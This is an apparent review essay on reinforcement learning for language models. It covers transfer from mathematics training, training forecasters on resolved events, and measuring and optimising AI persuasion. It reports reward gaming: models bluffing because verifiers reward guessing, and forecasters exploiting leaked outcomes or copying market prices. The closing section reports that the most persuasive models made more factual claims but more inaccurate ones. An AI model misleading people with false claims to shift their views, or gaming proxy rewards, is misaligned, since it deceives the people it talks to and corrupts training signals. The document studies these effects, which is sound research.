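In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. They trained one copy with RLVR and another with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems.

| Test | Before training | After RL | After fine-tuning on solutions |
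|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning puzzles (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
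| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Spotting invented content (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

RL improved every score, while fine-tuning improved mathematics almost as much but lowered six of the eight other scores. This is probably because RL changed the model less. The words RL affected most included connectives such as "But" and "So", whereas fine-tuning also changed how the model used many words unrelated to the task. This fits the idea that RL teaches habits of reasoning, though a model can write "But" more often without reconsidering anything.

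Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas, although RL-trained models transferred theirs more consistently than fine-tuned ones.

The gains in the controlled experiment are probably less impressive than they look. About two thirds of the average gain on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests came from the planning puzzles, and the other three scores rose by an average of 9.5 points. A model straight from pre-training often fails to answer in the form a test requires, so some of the largest gains, which started from scores near 10%, may come from learning to give a clear answer. None of the tests required open-ended judgment. Even the planning puzzles specify exactly what each move does, so solving them doesn't involve the guesswork of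 planning a business.

Cheng and colleagues trained two models on 48,000 problems from the same mathematics collection. They used the same Qwen model and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming but not at everything else.

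Fine-tuning on solutions made Gemma worse at everything outside mathematics, but it improved some of Qwen's non-mathematics scores. On GPQA, the fine-tuned Qwen beat the RL-trained versions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen did better because the solutions came from a larger Qwen model. So whether training on mathematics helps elsewhere depends on the training method, the starting model and the test.

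Transfer between similar tasks is more dependable. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training Kimi K2.7 Code, a model already strong at programming, on 1,700 tasks written by experts raised its scores on six outside programming benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. One of these benchmarks consisted of projects lasting several hours, much longer than the training tasks, and the number of projects the model completed rose from 1 to 5 out of 20. The model's behaviour changed in ways that the training tasks had rewarded.

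### Transfer to open-ended requests

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come closer to testing judgment. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 requests each, changing only the requests and the source of the reward. The mathematics problems had known answers, but the chat requests did not, so a preference model scored the responses to them. A separate model then judged the trained models' answers to new open-ended requests against an older model's answers. The last two columns give the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

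| Training requests and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics with a verifier, half chat with a preference model | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
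| Half mathematics, half chat, preference model for both | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier improved conversation. On Arena-Hard, the gain was 71% as large as the gain from chat training, and on AlpacaEval it was 45% as large. Using a larger number of checkable questions doesn't seem to close the gap. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored only 65.0 on Arena-Hard and 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

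Chat training still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after Yin and colleagues corrected for the length and formatting of answers. However, a model trained to score well with a preference model may have an unfair advantage when another model judges it. The study also used small models and did not compare their answers with people's.

Chat training also transferred to mathematics, raising MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though it never used a known answer. Most of the gains in mathematics and code appeared with only 1,000 training requests, while conversation kept improving with more chat requests. One explanation is that the model could already do much of the mathematics, and almost any reasonable reward brought this ability out.

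*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) studied whether skill at judging answers, rather than producing them, transfers between subjects. Models that learned to pick the best of several mathematics solutions also became better at picking programs, but learning to pick programs did little for mathematics. The paper suggests this is because tests of code give a less accurate reward. Since both subjects have right answers, the result may not extend to choosing between two business plans.

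### Whether RL adds ability or makes it more reliable

As the first section described, Yue and colleagues found that base models solved more problems than their RLVR-trained versions when both had many attempts. If RLVR only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, training on mathematics might bring out good judgment the model already had, but couldn't create any.

Yue and colleagues also found that on the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved, and was already fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions. As training continued, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems that a model could solve. The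 researchers left open whether much more RL would too.

Longer training has produced mixed results, and the choice of problems seems to matter more than the length of training. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which prolonged RL extended the range of problems a model could solve, mainly on tasks it had initially done poorly on. They found a similar pattern in their own 200-step runs. On a puzzle called BoxNet, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. On most mathematics tests, the success rate with 1,024 attempts fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

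*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also found that RL extended the range of logic puzzles a model could solve, which were probably rare in pre-training, while gains in mathematics mostly drew on what the base model could already do. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) applied RL to a model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, and RL still improved results when the model had 128 attempts at each problem. The gain was 5% on programming problems but only 1.2% on the 2025 AIME.

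*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss of range to training too long on problems the model can already solve. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised success within 256 attempts above the base model's level, while training on easier ones could lower it. The paper also reports that during training the model came to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times. This is weaker evidence, because the model would have solved some of them by luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries on average has a 60% chance of failing all of the first 256 tries and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, even without training.

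Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose RL raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 0.01% to 1% per try. Its chance of solving the problem within 256 tries then rises from 2.5% to 92%, which looks like a new ability. But the original model would almost certainly have solved the problem within a million tries, so RL could also be described as making an existing ability more reliable.

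*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how small improvements in reliability can let a model solve problems it almost always failed to solve before, even if it learns no new kind of step. If a solution has 30 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 800 tries. If training raises the rate for each step to 95%, it succeeds about once in five.

Researchers who study models' internals also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes which outputs a model tends to produce, but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. It is also unclear how RLVR's effect varies with model size. *LUMOS* (2026)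 suggests that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in smaller models but mostly improves reliability at 32 billion parameters. But in the 2025 cross-domain study, the 32-billion-parameter model was the one that stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME at every number of attempts tested.

For judgment, reliability may matter more than range, since without a verifier a company may not be able to pick out the one excellent plan among 256. Getting an excellent plan on the first try would therefore be very valuable, even if the model could already write one occasionally. But a reward for correct mathematics doesn't favour excellent plans over mediocre ones, so it can help only if the habits of reasoning it reinforces also lead to better plans.

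### Uneven skills in the strongest models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index for comparing models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable's 167. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) had already found that most generations of Claude were stronger in software than in mathematics, relative to their overall scores, though the gap in mathematics may be narrowing.

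If skill in mathematics carried over completely, the best model at mathematics should also be the best at a closely related subject like software engineering. The comparison is therefore evidence against very strong transfer, but only mild evidence, because Anthropic may have trained more on software.

Comparisons like this can't show how much skill transfers, because companies don't train their models on mathematics alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to combined work on pre-training, RL and alignment, and Yin and colleagues note that commercial developers often combine verifiers with preference models. The same problem affects any attempt to attribute general models' gains in forecasting to mathematics training. To isolate transfer, a company would have to train two versions of a leading model that differed only in their mathematics training, then test both on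 judgment.

Current models can be highly skilled at mathematics and still do unreliable work elsewhere. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later gave six models, including Astra's successor, tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

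### What the training can cost

Yin and colleagues trained a model on requests that were half mathematics and half chat. Scoring the mathematics with a verifier instead of the preference model raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5. The score on Arena-Hard, which also tests chat, hardly changed, so the harm to conversation was not consistent.

A similar trade-off has appeared in a leading model, though not in a controlled experiment. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra did better analysis than its predecessor on long office tasks but presented its work less well. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether training on mathematics contributed to this.

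Training can also make a model's approaches less varied. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after mathematics training, using 16 answers per question from each version. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, though 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers. Settling on a good method helps when a question has one right answer, but someone looking for an original business strategy would probably prefer more variety.

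Training on mathematics and code may also make models overconfident, because most verifiers give no credit for admitting uncertainty. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" earns nothing. One of the verifiers in Yin and colleagues' study deducted half a point when it found no final answer, but nothing for a wrong answer. This kind of training rewards guessing, and the habit could carry over to advice, where a confident wrong answer can do more harm than an admission of doubt.

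There is little evidence that training on mathematics and code improves judgment elsewhere. Huan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics slightly improved a model's ability to spot invented content, but they did not measure how confident the model was in its own answers. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate (roughly, how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one) was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. So a model can become much better at mathematics and less prone to bluffing at the same time, though OpenAI may have trained against bluffing separately.

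## Forecasting, where events supply the reward

Later events show how good a forecast was, so developers can use them to train a model directly, without relying on transfer from mathematics or on a person or another model to judge the forecasts. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as teams of professional forecasters on short, well-defined questions, but no controlled comparison has shown them to be clearly better overall.

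### Turning outcomes into rewards

In outcome feedback, the model reads the evidence available so far and gives a probability that something will happen, such as a company filing to go public by March. The question *resolves* when the answer becomes known. A *scoring rule* then converts the probability and the outcome into a reward. As in RLVR, the model makes several attempts at each question, and training favours the attempts that score best.

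The most common rule is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

(p − y)²,

where p is the probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the score with its sign reversed. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. A model that says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so its average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it says 90%, its average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, if the true chance is q, the average score is

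q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero only when p equals q, so an honest forecast gets the best average score. Many simpler rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, then for an event with a 70% chance, the average penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

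The *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, also rewards honesty, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the Brier score but increases the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9.

Honest forecasts score better only on average. In the example, the event happens 70% of the time, and whenever it does, the exaggerated forecast of 90% gets the better score. Developers would need questions about roughly 165 independent events of this kind to detect the honest forecaster's advantage reliably.

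### Four training experiments

Old news is one source of questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used news articles published up to a chosen date to generate yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. A separate model looked up the outcomes in later news. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 of these questions, using the logarithmic score as the reward, and tested it on 293 later questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a Qwen model seven times as large without this training scored 0.211.

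The starting model was hardly better than always predicting 50%. Its probabilities differed from how often the events happened by about 22 percentage points on average, and training reduced this to 10. An average error of 22 points adds at least 0.22², or about 0.05, to the Brier score. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from learning how confident to be, rather than from understanding events better. Turtel and colleagues did not compare the model with human forecasters.

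*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on questions about events that haven't happened yet. Every evening, the system collects about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model has to search the web at least once before it answers. The system stores the model's searches and reasoning, then looks up the outcomes the following evening and computes the rewards. Three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of this training. On some days they beat GPT-5.4 with web search on a separate set of questions.

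One event can also provide several training examples. In *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model forecasts each event on several dates before it resolves, searching only news published by each date. This turned 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, so the researchers summed the squared errors across all the answers, which gives higher scores than the ordinary Brier score. The starting model, GLM-4.5-Air, scored 0.731, and spreading the probability evenly over the answers would have scored 0.771. Training on one date per event lowered the score to 0.668, and training on several dates lowered it to 0.626.

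Ye and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned to find better evidence or to use evidence better. They gave several models fixed sets of articles and asked for forecasts. The articles the trained model found improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Given identical articles, the trained model beat the starting model by about 0.06. Even with no articles it was 0.035 better, so part of what it had learned was to make more sensible first guesses. The trained model was still clearly worse than Polymarket's crowd. It typically gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd did, up from about half before training.

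In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open Qwen model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, letting it choose its own searches but hiding the market price. They report that on 265 later questions it beat every leading model they tested, scoring 0.254 (lower is better) against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than any of the models, and the crowd scored about 0.189.

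The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%. The models also had little to read. In one published run, two of the three searches returned nothing, and a filter blocked the page Claude tried to open.

Outcome feedback clearly improves weak forecasters. But none of these experiments started with one of the strongest models or produced a forecaster better than skilled people, so they don't show that the method can take a model past the limit set by human data.

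### Leaks, extreme forecasts and waiting

The filter that blocked Claude's page was meant to prevent leaks. If a model can find an article written after the event, it can look up the outcome instead of forecasting it. Afifi and colleagues block betting sites, remove pages dated after the forecast, and have another model check the remaining pages for hints about the outcome.

In 2024, several research groups reported that language models forecast about as well as superforecasters, and one announced a superhuman system. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why several of these results were unreliable. Some web searches had returned articles published after the event. Some researchers had used events from before the models' training data ended, so the models could remember the outcomes. Other samples were too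 small to support the conclusions. In summer 2024, ForecastBench tested models on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. Superforecasters scored 0.096 (lower is better), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122, about the same as the median forecast from members of the public.

Live questions prevent leaks but let the model copy other forecasters. Han and colleagues let their models look up betting odds. When Afifi and colleagues made the market price visible, every model's score moved close to the crowd's, and none reliably beat it. A model that learns to copy the price earns a good reward, but this brings back the human-data ceiling, because the model's skill is then limited to that of the people who set the price.

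Some versions of RL also push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, because they divide the rewards for each question by how much those rewards vary. The same division is harmless in mathematics. Suppose a model makes two attempts at the 70% question, one saying 60% and the other 80%. If the event happens, the higher forecast scores better by 0.12. If it doesn't, the lower forecast scores better by 0.28. These differences cancel out on average, since 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.3 × 0.28, so training doesn't move the model away from 70%. After the division, both differences count equally. The higher forecast scores better seven times out of ten, so the model drifts upwards.

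Ye and colleagues confirmed this by training with and without the division. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme and its scores got worse, although it picked the most likely answer about as often. The remedy is to leave the division out, as Turtel and colleagues also did.

Waiting for outcomes is harder to fix. Han and colleagues asked only about the next day, but an average of about 36% of the answers were still missing when they looked them up. Some websites published results late, and some events had been rescheduled. The system discarded these questions, which wastes computing time and could teach the model mostly about events that resolve on schedule. Training on past events avoids the wait, but those events must be more recent than the model's knowledge. Each new model knows about more recent events, so developers can no longer use many of their old questions.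 Outcomes that take years are a much bigger problem, and they matter most in long-horizon planning.

Lee and colleagues point out that a model can also earn a decent reward with poor reasoning, because most questions have only two answers and a badly argued "yes" is often correct. Luck helps less in maths, where a wrong proof rarely ends in the right number.

### How AI compares with people

Metaculus has run the most informative series of live comparisons. In each tournament, ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the professionals' answers into one team forecast and those of ten leading bots into another. In spring 2026 it chose the bots for the team by their performance on other questions, so that none could qualify through luck on the shared ones. The 99 shared questions included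 how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season in which both teams competed:

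| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots caught up quickly after mid-2025. In summer 2026, the difference was 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935, so equally good teams would very often differ by at least this much. The p-value also implies a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction, so either side could have a modest lead. The spring result was more precise, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

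The best individual forecasters are still people. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Most bots are also much weaker than the best ones. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, so only the strongest AI systems can forecast as well as professionals.

The two sides may have different strengths. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the bots were ahead by 3.47 points on numerical questions, but behind by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. The comparison included only 21 numerical and 9 multiple-choice questions, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

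ForecastBench shows similar results, though its human baseline is weaker. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. The institute considers these a better test of judgment than its other questions, which ask about regularly published data such as share prices and economic statistics. On the data questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

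The human forecasts dated from 2024, however, and the institute planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026. Good Judgment objects to the choice of market questions and also notes that the institute itself found a 0.994 correlation between GPT-4.5's forecasts and market prices. Parity on these questions could be partly due to access to the crowd's opinion.

Bots have also done well in open competitions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus contest open to people and bots. A year earlier he had argued that models couldn't compete with the best people on political and social questions, but he now thinks they are close. Although he works with an AI forecasting company, he describes these results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

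### Predicting business results

AI had a much larger lead in two tests of business forecasting, but it was compared with different people. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Models compared every pair of projects and predicted which would raise more. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking and later compared it with the amounts raised. They gave the same task to 346 managers, recruited through a survey site, and had three investors with MBAs rank the projects.

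A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1 with the outcome, and a random one would average 0. The human rankings scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74, putting about 79% of pairs in the right order. Combining people's judgments, or combining people with AI, did not beat the best model alone.

Because the outcomes were still unknown, leaks can't explain this result. But 30 projects is a small sample, and the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.5 to 0.87. The best score among several models also tends to overstate that model's skill. The managers had experience evaluating business options but weren't professional venture investors or superforecasters. The test also measured appeal to Kickstarter's backers, not business success. The result is good evidence that AI can beat ordinary managers at this kind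 of prediction, but it is weak evidence about how AI compares with the best human forecasters.

Roberts (2026) reports in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* that in November 2026, a startup called Samaya predicted company earnings more accurately than Wall Street's estimates in 40 of 50 cases. If the two were equally good forecasters, luck would almost never produce this result. However, companies like to beat the estimates and often encourage analysts to set them low, so a forecaster could win many of these contests by guessing slightly higher than the analysts. A fairer baseline would correct the analysts' estimates for this bias.

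### How much better forecasts could get

If people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, AI will level off near human accuracy, no matter how developers train it. Daniel Reeves defends this view by citing the study described earlier, in which prediction markets were only slightly better than simple statistical models. On this view, the remaining error is mostly chance, the q(1 − q) term in the Brier formula.

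Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that such small margins can hide useful improvements. In the sports data, a model based on each team's record had a root mean squared error (a measure of how far predictions typically miss) 0.8 percentage points lower than one based only on which team was playing at home. The market lowered the error by another 0.4 points, half as much as adding the teams' records did. Alexander also objects that evenly matched teams are unusually hard to predict, but Reeves and his co-authors had already tested this by looking only at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The typical error was still 13.0 points for the best market and 13.5 for the simple model.

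World events seem more predictable than sports. Metaculus's professionals beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.13 on the Brier score, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. But these figures measure only how much people have predicted so far, which may be most of what is predictable or only a small part of it.

Alexander makes three estimates of the maximum on the 100-point scale described earlier, where the best human team scores 40 to 50. If AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on the simple model in Reeves's study, it will reach 56. If it improves by as much as Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, improved on ordinary professionals, it will reach 65. The comparison with chess gives 85. He is about 70% confident that AI will far surpass top humans.

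These estimates are too loose to support that level of confidence. Each assumes that AI's advantage will match some past advance, which isn't evidence about how predictable events are. The lowest estimate is also only 6 to 16 points above the best human team, so it fits the prediction that AI will level off slightly above people about as well as it fits Alexander's view.

Parity with professionals still looks more like a stage in AI's progress than a limit. The bot team went from 20 points behind to nearly level in about a year, and two close seasons are too few to show that progress has stopped. If Samotsvety really is better than ordinary professionals, the professionals can't be at the limit of what is predictable. But its high score comes partly from its own published record, and a reviewer of Alexander's estimates put the score nearer 40 than 50. Some of AI's weaknesses also look easy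 to fix. For example, De Neufville mentions that bots can't read some web pages that people can.

There is less reason to expect AI to go far beyond the best human forecasters. No published result shows how close those forecasters are to the limit of forecasting accuracy, and that limit probably differs between subjects. A few more seasons of the Metaculus tournament would provide evidence. If the bots move clearly ahead, people were not at the limit. If successively better models all stay level with the professionals, Reeves's view becomes more likely. Either result would also help test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting.

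### Longer and vaguer questions

Most of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within days or months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench are mainly those with the shortest time horizons. Short-term questions suit AI, which can quickly check the latest news and look up how often similar things have happened. For a ten-year forecast, the latest news matters less, and the important events may have no close precedent.

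Human forecasters' skill may not extend that far either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts collected in 2022 from 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the superforecasters and experts did about equally well. So an AI that matches superforecasters on questions about next month may not match the best people on questions about the next few years.

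Training could help with somewhat longer horizons. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of training on several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event resolved, but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Two weeks is still far short of a decade, and a developer who wanted thousands of ten-year outcomes would have to wait ten years for them.

Decisions also depend on questions that a simple yes or no can't settle. The main examples in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) are conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters, and that they expected gradual improvement.

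Causal questions are harder still. A bad economy might both help the Democrats win and continue after the election, so a crash could be more likely after a Democratic victory without the victory causing it. To score a causal forecast, someone would have to see what happened under both election results, but only one occurs. The institute is therefore testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on. They can then compare the outcomes, though this only answers causal questions about the game.

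AI progress itself has been particularly hard to forecast. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. That November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as the first section described. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasting methods that work elsewhere fail on AI progress, although a single surprise would prove little, since 5% events do happen.

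For a distant question, people can check only whether forecasters agree. Alexander wanted to know whether a new project to end respiratory infections would succeed. To make the question precise, he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. One AI system forecast 7%, another 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5 to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake. According to the first system, the United States also doesn't routinely measure how many people catch colds, so even in 2040 there might be no reliable answer to score the forecasts against.

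## Persuasion, where changes of opinion can be measured

Researchers can measure persuasion within minutes by asking listeners for their opinions, whereas they can't score a forecast about 2040 until 2040. In text conversations, AI already changes people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. Much of this lead seems to come from writing more and faster. When researchers limited an AI to human speed, it only matched the best people they tested.

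### How an opinion becomes a reward

Most experiments measure persuasion in four steps:

1. The listener rates a policy from 0 to 100, such as cutting Britain's carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food and fuel cost more.
2. A computer assigns the listener at random to a persuader or to a control group, which chats about something unrelated, such as cats.
3. They talk, usually for around ten minutes.
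4. The listener rates the policy again.

Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuaded group ends at 61, and the control group ends at 52. The persuasive effect is 11 − 2 = 9 points. Subtracting the control group's change removes changes that would have happened anyway, for example because people answer differently the second time.

The most direct reward is the change in each listener's rating. RL compares a model's attempts with one another, so changes that would have happened anyway mostly cancel out, and training doesn't need the control group. A developer who can't afford enough listeners can instead use a *learned predictor*, a model trained on past conversations to estimate how much a reply will change someone's opinion. Another option is a *simulated listener*, a model that plays the part of the person and reports a rating. Both are proxy rewards, because a persuader can score well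 with them without persuading any real people.

### What a direct reward would cost

The main problem with asking people directly is noise, because two people can react very differently to the same argument. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Their standard errors imply that listeners' final ratings have a standard deviation of about 15 points after adjusting for their first ratings. Most differences between persuaders are much smaller than that.

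To compare two persuaders, each talking to different people, an evaluator needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / d² ≈ 3,528 / d²

conversations with each, where d is the true difference in points. This is the formula from the section on human baselines, doubled because each listener now hears only one of the two. A 4-point difference takes about 220 conversations with each persuader, and a 1-point difference takes about 3,500.

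Training takes far more conversations, because the model has to learn from single ones. Suppose the true persuasiveness of the conversations a model might produce has a standard deviation of 2 points. (This is probably generous, since the averages for eight persuasion strategies in the *Science* study had a standard deviation of a little over 1 point.) The model then contributes a variance of 2² = 4, and noise contributes 15² = 225. Less than 2% of the variance in rewards comes from the model, so each update needs about 57 times as many attempts to be as precise as it would be with a noiseless reward.

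A modest RL run might make 8 attempts at each of 5,000 questions, or 40,000 in total. If listeners supplied the reward, that run would need about 2.3 million conversations. At nine minutes each and £12 an hour, the listeners' pay alone would come to about £4 million, though the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. A leading AI company could afford this, but few academic researchers could.

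### A predictor trained on real conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues instead trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how persuaded a listener would be at the end of a conversation. They used 56,283 conversations between people and AI persuaders, and the model had to make a prediction after every turn from the conversation so far. It also had to predict the listener's next message and later ratings of the conversation, which helped keep it from memorising the examples.

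During a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the predictor picked the one it predicted would work best. This is search rather than RL, and it puts fairly little optimization pressure on the proxy reward, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable the predictor would remain if a model were trained against it for hundreds of steps.

The predictor's gains carried over to real people. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, shifted opinions by 5.9 points without the predictor and by 9.0 with it. This 51% gain, the study's best-known result, made the model about as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. The stronger commercial models gained an average of only 0.6 points over a baseline of 9.8. One possible reason is that their 12 replies were more alike, which left the predictor less to choose between.

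When the researchers fine-tuned models on about 9,000 conversations in which listeners were persuaded more than expected, persuasiveness rose by only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Noise may explain the small gain. With the numbers assumed above, most of the top quarter of conversations would be there because the listener was easily persuaded, so the group would truly be only about a third of a point more persuasive than average.

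For strong models, being told how to persuade made a larger difference than the predictor did. Models told to rely on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to begin by listening at length, were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction. Giving the model information about the listener added only 0.4 points.

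General training by the developer can matter even more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. By comparison, ten times as much computing power in pre-training would add 1.6 points, on the study's best estimate.

### More claims, but fewer true ones

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and a smaller share of their claims were true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The predictor also lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

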